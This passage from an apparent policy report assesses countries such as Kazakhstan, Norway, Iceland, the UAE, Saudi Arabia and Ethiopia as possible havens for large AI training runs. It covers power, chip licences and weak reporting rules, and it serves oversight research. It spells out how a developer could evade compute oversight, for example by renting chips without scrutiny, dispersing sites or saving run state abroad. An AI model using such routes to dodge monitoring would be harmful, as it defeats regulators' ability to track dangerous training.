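The government already has strong control over the valley in practice. It allocated the land and approved the tariff, and the developer is a state-run company. The government's limits on cryptocurrency miners show that it will use this control. However, no known rule requires Kazakhtelecom to find out what Firebird's customers are training, and the government has a reason not to annoy those customers because it expects at least $3 billion a year in exports from the project.

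American officials also have leverage, because Firebird is an American company and needed a licence. If the 45,000 licensed chips cover only the first phase, Firebird will have to apply again to reach 100,000, and the United States could ask for reports on large training runs in return for approval.

Kazakhstan's relations with China may affect how the United States uses that hold. In June, Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure AI supply chains and give its members access to chips. It also joined the China-led World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). UA.News, citing the energy site OilPrice, reports that a draft State Department note would have barred WAICO members from Pax Silica. Secretary of State Marco Rubio later said that Central Asian countries could work with any state on AI infrastructure.

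Kazakhstan's double membership has not stopped Firebird from getting its licence, but Chinese customers are a harder problem. Qazinform's *Data Center Valley* reports that Kazakhtelecom has talked to large cloud companies from the United States, China and India. Under the November rule, however, a Chinese company could rent only about 300 Grace Blackwell chips there without a further licence. If Energy China's data centre used Chinese chips, it would not face that limit, and American officials would have little say in what happened inside it.

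### Uzbekistan

Uzbekistan exempts qualifying data-centre investments from taxes and customs duties until 2040, according to Albeu. DataVolt, a Saudi company, is building a 12 MW liquid-cooled site in Tashkent, too small to pass the 25 MW gate, and has spoken of later phases of up to 500 MW and about $3 billion. The Carnegie Endowment puts DataVolt's commitment at more than €4.6 billion by 2030 and lists a $3.5 billion computing centre that a Chinese company, Shanghai LinkWise, plans in the western region of Karakalpakstan. w.media's *Kazakhstan and Uzbekistan attracting global investments into AI and digital infrastructure* (2026) reports that DataVolt and the telecoms company Beeline are exploring another site in Bukhara.

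Uzbekistan makes most of its power from natural gas. Its gas production is falling, and it has imported Russian gas since 2023 to make up for the decline. It had severe power cuts in the cold January of 2023. It has added a lot of solar power since then, but solar helps least on winter evenings. The ranking should not assume a surplus until someone shows that Uzbekistan has spare power in January.

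### The four countries against the criteria

| Condition | Kazakhstan | Kyrgyzstan | Tajikistan | Uzbekistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surplus power | fails now, official target 2027 | fails until at least 2029 | fails in winter, provisional | not shown |
| Operational AI site of 25 MW | none, 50 MW due in mid-2027 | none known | none known | none known, 12 MW under construction |
| Access to chips | passes, with 880 installed and 45,000 licensed | no evidence of arrivals | no evidence of arrivals | no evidence of large arrivals |
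| Connection of 10 Gbit/s | likely | unchecked | unchecked | likely in Tashkent |
| Weak oversight | stays in the ranking | stays, law unchecked | stays, law unchecked | stays, law unchecked |
| Electricity price | from 2.5 cents | no data-centre tariff known | no data-centre tariff known | no data-centre tariff known |
| Time to power | about 20 months, if on schedule | unknown | unknown | unknown |

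None of the four countries qualifies as a compute haven today. Kyrgyzstan has announced a 200-hectare data-centre park in Naryn, and Tajikistan has announced a regional AI centre with support from Nvidia, but neither project removes the winter power shortage.

Kazakhstan could have a working AI site within a year, even while the country is still short of electricity. A government can reserve power for a favoured customer, so the ranking's requirement for surplus power may be too strict here. The ranking should mark Kazakhstan as provisional once the first 50 MW is running, even if the national deficit remains. In a cold winter, officials may have to choose between Firebird's data centre and other users. They restricted cryptocurrency miners in a similar shortage, but Firebird's chips are worth far more to the budget.

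## Iceland and Norway: cheap power and delayed EU rules

Norway gets about nine-tenths of its electricity from hydropower, but it avoids the winter shortages of Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. Its reservoirs can store about 87 TWh, more than half the country's annual consumption, so operators can save summer meltwater for the cold months. In 2024 Norway exported about 18 TWh more electricity than it imported. Iceland has dams and geothermal plants, but much less power to spare.

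Iceland and Norway are possible compute havens because the EU's AI Act does not yet apply in either country. They look like odd places to find one, since both belong to NATO and have strong courts and competent civil services.

### How an EU regulation reaches the two countries

An EU regulation binds member states directly, but Norway and Iceland are outside the EU and adopt its single-market rules through the EEA Agreement, which adds several steps.

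First, the EEA Joint Committee has to incorporate the regulation into the EEA Agreement. The committee consists of representatives of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and usually meets eight times a year, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *New legal acts incorporated into the EEA Agreement on 5 June* (2026). If a country's constitution requires parliamentary approval, the decision takes effect only after parliament has approved it. The country then has to make the regulation part of its national law. Article 7 of the agreement requires it to adopt the text unchanged, apart from any adaptations the committee has agreed.

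These steps often take years. Euractiv's *Les pays de l'EEE dans le collimateur de Bruxelles pour leur retard* reports that the backlog reached a record 671 acts this year, up from 506 in 2014. The Council of the EU (2026) counted 595 in April, and the Norwegian Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 556 in June. The backlog changes with every meeting and every EU deadline, and the counts may not all use the same definition. The April figure slightly overstates the delay, because 214 of the 595 acts were less than six months late.

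Parliaments add to the delay. The agreement allows six months for national approval, and 26 of the committee's decisions were overdue in April.

In one of the longest delays, Iceland took until 2025 to adopt a food regulation from 2002. But the EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, took effect in the EEA countries in July 2018, only two months after it began to apply in the EU, so governments can keep up when they want to. In September the Commission official responsible for EEA countries said that the EEA agreement has no built-in delay.

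### The AI Act's status in December 2026

The AI Act is not part of the EEA Agreement, according to a Norwegian government note last updated on 12 November and reproduced in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). The government had not decided when a Norwegian AI law would give the Act effect. The Act does not bind anyone in Iceland through the EEA either, because the same EEA Joint Committee decision would cover both countries. The committee's December decisions still need to be checked, as does whether Iceland has prepared its own bill.

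Norway expected to move faster. In December 2024 the government called quick adoption a priority so that its rules would not differ from the EU's, according to Europalov's *KI-forordningen om europeisk regelverk for kunstig intelligens*. It published a draft law in the summer of 2025 and planned for it to take effect in late summer 2026. Digi.no's *Nye EU-regler for KI, Norge og EØS henger ennå langt etter* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the digital minister was aiming only to present a bill in spring 2027, depending on negotiations with the EU.

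The EU also amended the Act in July, while Norway was preparing to adopt it. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the amendments, is marked as relevant to the EEA, so Norway has to adopt them too. Teige (2026) notes in *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* that the government opened a consultation on the amendments on 30 October, but the consultation does not change any rule now in force.

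Supervision of general-purpose models is harder to settle than the timetable. The Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules for these models, but the EFTA Surveillance Authority normally supervises companies in EEA countries outside the EU. The committee therefore has to agree on who could demand documents from a developer in Oslo and who could fine it.

The EU's regulation on crypto-assets provides a precedent. A draft decision from the European Commission largely copies the arrangement for financial services, in which EU authorities prepare some binding decisions and the EFTA Surveillance Authority formally adopts them. A similar arrangement for AI models seems workable, but the EFTA Surveillance Authority would have to act quickly on technical advice from Brussels.

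Digi.no's *Norske bedrifter begår en farlig tankefeil om KI-loven* (2026), an opinion piece by an AI company executive, assumes that Norway will adopt the AI Act in 2027. That is possible if the bill arrives in spring, though a delay into 2028 would not be surprising. Another recent case fits the later date about as well. The EU adopted its carbon border charge, a levy on carbon-heavy imports, in May 2023, and the committee's decision to extend it to Norway and Iceland took effect on 18 November this year, according to The Brussels Times' *Iceland, Norway align with EU's carbon border policy, expanding impact zone*. The same three-and-a-half-year interval would bring the AI Act into the agreement in December 2027.

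In August, Icelandic voters rejected further talks on joining the EU. As a member, Iceland would have had to apply the Act directly.

### What already binds a data centre

The Norwegian minister told reporters in August that AI remained regulated despite the delay, because the data-protection, criminal and copyright laws still apply. They do, but none of them requires anyone to report a large training run.

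Norway's register of data centres is more useful to an overseer, and few of the other candidate countries have a similar one. Since 2025, operators of sites with more than 0.5 MW of subscribed power have had to register with the Norwegian Communications Authority (Nkom). They must say who they are, where the site is and what kinds of service they provide. The threshold is a fiftieth of the 25 MW used in this ranking, so every site large enough to matter here should be on the register.

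But the register describes the data centre and includes little about its tenants. A cloud company can truthfully register as a provider of AI computing without telling Nkom that one customer has occupied half the building for four months.

Norway's government can also intervene without an AI law. Under the Security Act it can stop activity that threatens national security, even by a company not covered by the rest of the Act. In March 2021 it used this power to block the sale of Bergen Engines, a maker of ship engines, to a Russian-controlled buyer. A dangerous training run might meet the same test, but someone would have to tell the government about it before it could act.

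The AI Act already applies to developers in Iceland and Norway who sell their models in the EU. The Norwegian government expects the Commission's new procedures for testing models and fining providers to have little effect in Norway, because the country has few or no providers of general-purpose models. The companies most likely to train large models there are foreign ones that rent data-centre space.

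Mondaq's *EU Tightens Controls On Emerging Technologies* (2026) explains that the EU is adding advanced computing chips to its list of goods that need an export licence, and that Norway is expected to do the same. The controls would make it harder to move chips from Norway to a country with weaker oversight, but would not affect what a tenant does with chips that stay in Norway.

### Power prices and spare power

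Norway has five power price zones. In 2024 wholesale power averaged roughly 4.5 to 5.5 US cents per kilowatt-hour in the three southern zones and about 3 cents in the two northern ones. These averages exclude grid charges and taxes, and the ranking should use current prices instead. Power is cheaper in the north because the region has a lot of hydropower, few people and limited transmission capacity to the south.

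In the Carnegie model, each cent off the power price is worth $59 million over the life of a 100 MW site, so a saving of 2.5 cents is worth about $150 million. That would make up for a little over three months of delay. A developer who could connect in the south this year would therefore do better than one who waited until next winter for cheaper power in the north.

Norwegian grid companies have to connect new customers, but only when the grid can take the load, and large projects queue for capacity. Norway exported 18 TWh in 2024, an average of about 2,050 MW, but this national surplus does not guarantee 100 MW at a particular site, because the developer still needs to find a substation that can deliver it.

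Iceland's grid has no link to any other country. The state-owned company Landsvirkjun generates most of the electricity, and aluminium smelters use about two-thirds of the national total. Landsvirkjun's large industrial customers paid roughly 4 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2022 and 2023, excluding transmission charges, close to the price in Paraguay.

A 100 MW data centre would use 0.88 TWh a year, which is between 4% and 5% of Iceland's electricity generation and about 0.6% of Norway's. Iceland can't import power in a dry year, and when reservoirs ran low in the winters of 2021–22 and 2023–24, Landsvirkjun reduced supplies to smelters, fishmeal factories and data centres. Iceland therefore has little or no surplus power in the ranking's sense. A new wind farm of about 120 MW will help somewhat.

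Both countries have become less welcoming to cryptocurrency miners. In Iceland, Landsvirkjun stopped accepting miners' requests for new power in December 2021. Norway's government announced plans in June 2025 to temporarily ban new data centres that use the most power-hungry kind of mining, though the outcome of that plan needs checking. These decisions are good evidence that officials will restrict computing when they see little benefit in it.

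They may be less willing when the site pays a large share of local grid costs. A bitcoin mine in Hadsel, in northern Norway, closed in 2024 after complaints about noise. It had been the local grid company's largest customer, and the company then raised everyone else's charges by about a fifth.

### Data centres and cables

Both countries already have data centres built for AI chips. The capacities below come from company announcements made up to the end of 2025, so the figures for recent projects are planned capacities and may be out of date.

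| Site | Developer | Main tenant | Power | Stage when last announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narvik, Norway | Nscale and Aker | Microsoft | 230 MW, possibly 290 MW more | under construction, chips due by the end of 2026 |
| Vennesla, Norway | Bulk | CoreWeave | 42 MW at first | due to open in mid-2025 |
| Glomfjord, Norway | Nscale | various | 30 MW, later 60 MW | operational |
| Hamar, Norway | Green Mountain | TikTok | up to 150 MW | partly operational, mostly ordinary servers |
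| Reykjanes, Iceland | atNorth | Crusoe | 57 MW after expansion | partly operational |
| Reykjanes, Iceland | Verne | Nscale | 15 MW | due during 2026 |

The Narvik project is the largest. Nscale, a British cloud company, and Aker, a Norwegian industrial group, announced it as Stargate Norway in July 2025, with OpenAI as the first intended customer. Microsoft signed a five-year contract for capacity there two months later. Nscale and Aker planned to install 100,000 Nvidia chips by the end of this year. If each chip needs 2.4 kW, as at Firebird's Armenian site, they would need 240 MW in total, close to the first phase's 230 MW.

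With all 100,000 chips running, the Narvik site could perform 10^26 operations in less than two weeks. Running constantly at 230 MW, it would use about 2 TWh a year, or 11% of Norway's 2024 net electricity exports. If it opens on schedule, it will open about 17 months after the announcement, the same as Kuntur's wait for its first large block of power in Paraguay. An overseer should find out how many chips are running and who rents them now, since contracts of this size often change hands.

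The Glomfjord site shows how quickly a cryptocurrency mine can become an AI data centre. The site already had hydropower and a strong grid connection when Nscale's former parent company bought it.

TikTok's site at Hamar stores European users' data, so it adds little AI capacity today. Because TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is Chinese, the November rule limits how much AI computing it could rent there without an American licence.

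Norway has several undersea cables to Britain, Denmark and North America, and land routes through Sweden. Iceland has four cables, to Scotland, Denmark, Ireland and Greenland. One broken cable would not cut off either country, and any of the AI sites in the table should be able to lease far more than 10 Gbit/s.

Both countries pass the test for chip access. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have given Norway almost unrestricted access as one of 18 close allies, but it would have put Iceland in the middle group, with capped imports.

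### Regulated states in waiting, or an open gap?

People who think the delay is harmless can point out that Norway and Iceland will eventually adopt the Act almost word for word. A developer who invests billions in a site for twelve years gains little from a delay that may end in two. Both governments are also close US allies and could expect Washington to react if they sheltered a reckless project.

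But a gap of a year or more is long enough for a tenant, who has not invested in the site. A tenant who starts in January could finish a training run before the Storting, Norway's parliament, receives the bill.

The second argument is right about the timing but overstates the Act's effect, because the duties for general-purpose models depend on where the developer sells them. If the Act became Norwegian law, the main change would be for developers who sell such models in Norway or Iceland, a combined market of about 6 million people, but nowhere in the EU.

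For the same reason, the delay should not give Norway a worse score than Germany, whose officials would not automatically hear of a large training run either.

The law mainly gives Norway an agency with a mandate and staff. The government has chosen Nkom to coordinate AI supervision, and Nkom already keeps the register of data centres. With both roles, Nkom could know more about large-scale computing than most regulators do.

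In both Iceland and Norway, public bodies must approve a large site or its power supply. Iceland's state power company has restricted data centres, and Norway has at least moved to restrict cryptocurrency miners. Neither country is known to have a rule that lets officials demand to know who each tenant is and how much computing it uses, so both have an important weakness on one of the ranking's three questions.

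| Condition | Norway | Iceland |
|---|---|---|
| Surplus power | passes, subject to local grid queues | fails in dry winters |
| Operational AI site of 25 MW | provisional pass | provisional pass |
| Access to chips | passes | passes |
| Connection of 10 Gbit/s | passes | passes |
| Weak oversight | stays in the ranking, with a low score | stays in the ranking, with a fairly low score |
| Electricity price | about 3 to 5.5 cents before grid charges | about 4 cents before transmission |
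| Time to power | about 17 months for Narvik, if on schedule | not known for a new site |

Norway therefore does better at the gates than Paraguay or any of the four Central Asian countries, even though its institutions are much stronger, because it already has the chips and working data centres that they are still waiting for. A developer planning to hide a run would probably dislike a country with a public register and only a few well-known sites. But a developer who just wanted to rent 25,000 chips without being asked questions could do so there today if a cloud company had them available.

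Norway could fix most of this without waiting for the EU. If it extended the register to require operators to report any customer using more than a set amount of computing, Nkom would learn of a large training run while it was still going on.

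## The Gulf, Ethiopia and other countries with cheap power

Norway can buy Nvidia chips without an American licence, but the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia had to negotiate for theirs. Both Gulf states have the money, land, fuel and undersea cables for very large data centres, and neither has a general law on training AI models. The United States' demands in return for the chips therefore matter more to an overseer than either country's own laws.

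### Electricity in the UAE

The UAE used about 173 TWh of electricity in 2025, of which data centres used 3 TWh, according to The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster under construction near Abu Dhabi, would use almost three times as much as all those data centres if it ran at full load. It is the first phase of the UAE-US AI Campus, a planned 5 GW site that would add about a quarter to the country's electricity use.

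Electricity demand peaks in summer because of air conditioning, and the UAE has spare power in winter. In 2023 the American Bitcoin mining company Marathon and its Abu Dhabi partner Zero Two announced 250 MW of mines that would run on the emirate's excess power. A data centre that trains models all year would also need power during the summer peak.

New power stations should supply the campus's first gigawatt through the summer. The state-owned companies Masdar and EWEC are building a $6.1 billion project with 5.2 GW of solar panels and 19 GWh of batteries, which is due in 2027 and should deliver 1 GW day and night. When full, the batteries could supply that gigawatt for 19 hours, which is longer than any night. EWEC is also building a 1 GW gas power station with the utility Taqa, specifically for data centres. The campus's other four gigawatts do not yet have matching new power stations.

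The tariff for Stargate is not public, but the solar project gives an idea of the cost. If its owners finance the $6.1 billion at 6% over 25 years, they need about $477 million a year:

$477 million / (1,000 MW × 8,760 hours) ≈ $54 per MWh

That is 5.4 cents per kilowatt-hour before running costs and replacement batteries, which is already more than Paraguay charges. As GovAI's comparison suggested, cheap power is not the UAE's main attraction.

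The UAE doesn't allow companies to buy electricity directly from a generator. A commentator in The National counts this as a drawback for cloud companies that want clean power, but it is an advantage for an overseer because every large user has to go through a state utility.

### What is running near Abu Dhabi

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE are due by the end of this year. The Emirati ambassador says in Khaleej Times' *World's largest AI campus 'now under construction' in UAE* (2026) that the first chips had reached the country by May. An executive at Khazna, which is building the site, says in Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (2026) that the company enclosed two 100 MW buildings within about 12 months of the project's announcement. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the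 200 MW phase as nearly finished.

None of these reports describes chips running at the site, and The National reported in late October that the site's progress was unclear. If it opens this month, it will have taken about 19 months from the announcement in May 2025, slightly less than the 22 months in the Carnegie model.

The UAE probably meets the 25 MW requirement anyway. Microsoft said in November 2025 that it had brought chips equal to 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100s into the country and had licences for another 60,400. Together these would be about as fast as 26,000 H100s, so they could perform 10^26 operations in roughly 16 weeks if they all worked on one model. The chips may be spread across several buildings, and Microsoft uses many of them to serve customers, so the UAE's pass is provisional until someone confirms the size of a single site.

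### The terms of the Emirati chip deal

On 19 November 2025, the Commerce Department approved chip exports to G42, the Abu Dhabi company leading the campus, and to Humain, its Saudi counterpart (Pietsch, 2025, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. At 2.4 kW per chip, as at Firebird's Armenian site, 35,000 chips would need about 84 MW, less than half the power of Stargate's first phase.

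The approvals depend on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. The department did not specify the requirements, and the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) urged it to publish them. So outsiders can't tell whether G42 has to report who rents its chips or what those customers train on them.

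In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security eased its export controls much further for the UAE. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips but exempts approved buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* names the approved companies.

| Buyer in the UAE | Licence for advanced chips |
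|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | not needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | not needed |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | not needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund | needed, but the bureau intends to review applications favourably |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | needed, unless the bureau approves the company |

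By April, G42 and Core42 must either become American companies or ask the bureau to renew their approval. The rule does not specify what becoming an American company involves. June Park, a political economist quoted in EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its* (2026), expects Abu Dhabi to keep the status rather than restructure the companies. Park thinks the ambiguity will last "as long as the US sees commercial interest without evidence of risk".

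If the approval lapsed, G42 would presumably lose access to new chips but keep the ones already installed. The threat of a lapse is therefore weak against a training run already in progress, but stronger against an owner who replaces its chips every four years. Emirati government agencies face no deadline, so the United States cannot use the April date to pressure a ministry that trains its own model.

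The exemption applies only if every end user of the chips is an approved buyer. On a strict reading, end users could include customers who rent the chips remotely, and G42 could then serve very few of them without a licence. That reading is doubtful because the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export. The separate limit on Chinese customers applies either way.

The UAE also agreed, outside the rule, to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States in return for American chips, as Reuters reported in The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Unlike most host countries, the UAE has an export control officer stationed there by the bureau.

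These terms address an old American worry that Gulf states could help China without sending it chips. In late 2024, Konstantin Pilz told Transformer that they could do so by renting China computing power or by training models and sending them over. He also warned that the United States would lose influence over whether people used the chips responsibly, and the known terms do little about that.

The Emirati government could find out about any tenant of the AI company G42 on its own, by asking the company. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother, controls G42. This also means that nobody independent of the company supervises it. The UAE has no known rule requiring G42 to report large training runs.

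Some analysts see the dependence as temporary. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the Gulf gains autonomy over time by building itself into America's computing network. The Gulf investor MGX has also backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, so an American government that wanted to punish G42 would have to consider the effect on American AI companies.

### Strikes on data centres

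In March, Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data customers had kept in only one of its UAE zones. The following month Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, warned that data centres across the region could become targets if the fighting resumed. Iran's armed forces had already named Stargate UAE as a potential target in a video that showed its location on a map. Two sources confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

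Reuters' sources say Emirati planners are now reworking the campus. Most of it would become a network of sites across the country, with air defences and some buildings underground or inside mountains. The first phase will go ahead with changes to protect it. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned, and Khazna says all its existing data centres kept running during the attacks.

A developer can limit the damage from a strike by saving the state of a run abroad. A run of 10^26 operations would train a 900-billion-parameter model. The parameters and the records needed to resume training take up about 14 bytes per parameter, or 12.6 TB. Sending that over a 10 Gbit/s link takes under three hours, so the developer could easily save a copy every day. A strike would then destroy a day's work and deprive the developer of the chips, which may be impossible to replace quickly. Insurance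 and delay make the site less attractive, as in the Carnegie model's war scenarios, but they do not rule out training there.

Dispersal makes oversight harder. Inspectors would have more buildings to visit, and satellite photographs show much less of a hall inside a mountain, although its substation and cooling equipment must still be outside. The National's commentator notes that splitting clusters can reduce performance. Judging by the split training experiments, the loss may be small for two or three sites with good links. Each part of a 5 GW campus divided this way would still be far above 25 MW.

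The UAE has many undersea cables, and most of them land at Fujairah, outside the Strait of Hormuz. Saudi Arabia has coasts on both the Red Sea and the Gulf. But routes to Europe run close together through the Red Sea, where cable cuts near Jeddah, probably caused by a ship's anchor, slowed traffic across the region in September 2025. The UAE's score for independent routes is provisional until any cable damage from this year's war has been checked. Both countries should easily meet the 10 Gbit/s requirement.

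### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's plans are as large as the UAE's, but it has made less progress so far. Its main AI company is Humain, which the state's Public Investment Fund launched in May 2025 with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman as chairman. The state oil company Aramco took a 49% stake last month, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*.

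The National's *Saudi Arabia expands AI capacity with AMD and Cisco* (2026) reports that a cluster of Humain's AMD chips has been running since August. TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle* describes a Humain cloud service on Nvidia's B300 chips that already has government and business customers. Neither article gives the size of the system it describes. The table below also includes the plans reported in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) and Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first customer for AI giga campus at Neom*.

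| Humain project | Stage | Power | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMD cluster | operational | not published | since August 2026 |
| First Nvidia B300 systems | operational | not published | since about September 2026 |
| About 6,000 B300 chips | deployment due to start | 14 MW | late 2026 |
| About 21,000 Vera Rubin chips | announced, without final agreements | 70 MW | from June 2027 |
| Neom campus, first part | under construction | 100 MW of a planned 360 MW | from late 2027 |

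The dated projects add up to 184 MW, about a ninth of Humain's 2027 target of 1.7 GW (EnterpriseAM, *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW*, 2026). Humain has other partners and earlier announcements, but the target looks out of reach. Its goals of 3 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034 will depend on finding tenants. The first foreign tenant at Neom is Nebius, a Dutch cloud company that has signed a preliminary agreement for 50 MW.

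Saudi Arabia does not clearly meet the requirement for a 25 MW AI site today. The 6,000 B300 chips would use only 14 MW, but they would come close in practice because they could perform 10^26 operations in about seven months. If the Vera Rubin chips arrive on time, the country will meet the requirement in the middle of next year.

Power supply should not be a constraint. Saudi Arabia generates more than 400 TWh a year, mostly from oil and gas, and 1.7 GW of constant load would take less than 4% of that. As in the UAE, meeting demand is hardest in summer. Industry has for years paid 18 halalas (4.8 US cents) per kilowatt-hour, but current rates for data centres need checking. The state is also financing data centres' grid connections. One of the loans in the November financing, worth about $370 million, covers substations and lines that could eventually serve 1 GW of servers. The other, worth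 about $290 million, helps buy chips for 25 MW.

Saudi Arabia depends on American approval more than the UAE does. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* reports that no other Middle Eastern state received the UAE's new status in July, so Humain still needs licences. Its only approval with a published number is for 35,000 chips. Semafor's *Video AI startup shifts compute to Saudi as AI chips arrive* reports that Humain expects to need 400,000 over four years. The approval is counted in GB300 equivalents, and a Vera Rubin chip is several times faster than a GB300, so 21,000 Vera Rubin chips could exceed the remaining allowance. Humain will have to keep applying to Washington, which can attach conditions each time.

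Humain is owned by the state, the state oil company and, in effect, the crown prince, so the government can learn anything it wants about the company's tenants. Under the draft data-embassy law, it could agree not to seek that information. Luma AI, a Californian start-up, has moved some of its work running finished models to Humain. An unnamed American client has reserved 50 MW of the Vera Rubin chips for "advanced AI workloads", which could well include training.

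The war has reached Saudi Arabia too. A Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport on 10 October killed at least 13 people, and the kingdom then postponed its main investment conference. Humain chose Riyadh and Dammam, on the Gulf coast, for its first data centres.

### Ethiopia

Ethiopia has some of the cheapest power of any country in this ranking. It opened the Grand Ethiopian Renaissance Dam on the Blue Nile in September 2025, with 5,150 MW of turbines. The river can't run them all at full power for long. Ethiopia expects the dam to generate about 15,700 GWh in an average year, an average of about 1,800 MW.

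The reservoir holds more than a year of the river's flow, so Ethiopia can store the summer rains for the dry months, which Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan can do only in part. Ethiopia's risks are a run of dry years, a weak grid and competing demand for the power. About half of Ethiopians had no electricity at home when the dam opened. Kenya has a 25-year contract for 200 MW that was due to rise to 400 MW after three years, and Sudan, Djibouti and Tanzania also buy power.

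Bitcoin miners came to Ethiopia before AI developers did. They paid about 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour and had contracts for roughly 600 MW by 2025. In August 2025 the state power company said it would take no more miners because it had no power left to allocate to them. Kenya pays 6.5 cents, twice the miners' price, so the company has good reason to prefer exporting power once it has the transmission lines. Whether it has since offered power to AI data centres, and at what price, still needs checking.

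In the Carnegie model, paying 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 8 is worth $283 million to the owner of a 100 MW site over its life, about as much as the owner would lose from a six-month delay. A first large data centre in Ethiopia could easily be delayed longer than that. The commercial data centres in Addis Ababa are a few megawatts each, and none is known to hold a large cluster of AI chips. In 2024 the state's investment company signed a preliminary agreement with a subsidiary of Hong Kong's West Data Group for a $250 million data-mining and AI-training site, but no such site is known to be training models.

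The mines could be converted, but 19 of the first 21 miners to sign contracts were Chinese. Under the November rule, a Chinese company could use only about 750 H100s there without an American licence, which rules out most of the existing mines unless they change owners.

Ethiopia's own access to chips is also uncertain. The United States restricted arms exports to the country in 2021, during the war in Tigray, and chip exports to countries under an American arms embargo need a licence. An overseer should confirm which export-control list Ethiopia is on now before passing it on chip access. The country is landlocked, with fibre routes through Djibouti, Kenya and Sudan. It has a data-protection law but no known AI law that covers training.

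### Laos and Bhutan

Laos exports most of its electricity, mainly to Thailand, and buys some back in the dry season. Much of the exported power comes from dams built for Thai buyers under long contracts, so it isn't available to new buyers even in the wet season.

Laos began licensing cryptocurrency miners in 2021, and at the peak they used about 500 MW. By October 2025 their use had fallen to 150 MW, and the government planned to cut them off completely in early 2026, partly to free power for AI data centres and metal refining. If it did so, Laos has shown that it can disconnect large computing sites, which richer countries have not. No AI data centre as large as 25 MW is known there, and Laos is on one of the older US export-control lists, so chips sent there need a US licence. China Southern Power Grid, a Chinese state company, owns a majority of the company that runs the country's high-voltage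 lines. The Chinese government may therefore know more about a large data centre in Laos than the US government would.

Bhutan has a sharper seasonal problem, because most of its dams have little storage. It has about 3,500 MW of hydropower, but output drops to around 700 MW in winter. The country needs about 1,000 MW, so it sells power to India in summer and imports it in winter. Even with a new 1,020 MW plant that started up in 2025, it has no surplus in January.

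Bitcoin mining suits Bhutan because the machines can stop for the winter. Bhutan's sovereign fund mines bitcoin itself, and the Singapore company Bitdeer had about 600 MW of connected sites there by late 2025. An AI tenant that stopped for three months every year would waste a quarter of the life of its expensive chips. It could run on Indian power in those months, but that electricity would not be cheap. Bhutan's fibre routes also run through India, so India could stop a project it disliked by cutting off either the power or the fibre connection.

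Bhutan has given Gelephu, a special zone on the Indian border, its own legal system, with laws copied from Singapore and financial rules from Abu Dhabi. A data centre there could therefore fall under rules that don't apply in the rest of the country. None of the zone's known rules deal with AI training.

### Argentina's offer of light rules

Since 2024 President Javier Milei and his advisers have told American technology companies that Argentina will be a low-regulation alternative to Europe and could become one of the world's main AI hubs. A law for large investments also offers lower taxes and promises to keep the terms stable for 30 years. If loose AI rules were enough to attract data centres, Argentina should have started to get them.

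The best-known result is a letter of intent from October 2025, in which OpenAI and Sur Energy, an Argentine energy company, proposed a data centre of up to 500 MW in Patagonia, costing up to $25 billion. The letter does not oblige anyone to build it. No AI site of 25 MW is known to be operating in Argentina, and whether work has started in Patagonia still needs checking.

Power supply explains some of the delay. Patagonia has excellent wind and the Vaca Muerta field has plenty of gas, but the transmission lines to the rest of the country are nearly full, and Buenos Aires has blackouts in hot summers. A developer would probably have to build its own generation, so the power price would depend on the project more than on any national tariff. Several undersea cables land at Las Toninas, on the coast near Buenos Aires, far from the Patagonian sites. Chips shipped to Argentina do not generally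 need an American export licence, while those shipped to neighbouring Brazil have generally needed one since November.

Investors also have to consider the next government. The tax promise is law, but Milei has little policy on AI, and members of Congress have introduced several bills to regulate it. A developer who expects to train for six months can ignore that risk, but not one who has to finance a $25 billion site.

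### Smaller candidates and sanctioned Siberia

Armenia has chips but no cheap power. It gets its electricity from an ageing nuclear plant, dams, and gas imported from Russia and Iran. Firebird's 15 MW site there is below the 25 MW threshold, but it could perform 10^26 operations in about six and a half months. Armenia's main attraction was that Firebird could get an American licence.

Trinidad and Tobago signed agreements with American companies in July for what GZERO Media (2026) calls the first data centres of their kind in the Caribbean. The country generates nearly all its electricity from natural gas, and several undersea cables meet there. It has more power stations than it needs, but its gas fields have been in decline for years, so it may not have enough gas to run the spare ones. Critics there asked whether a country of 1.5 million people could supply the power and water. The sites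 are still at the planning stage.

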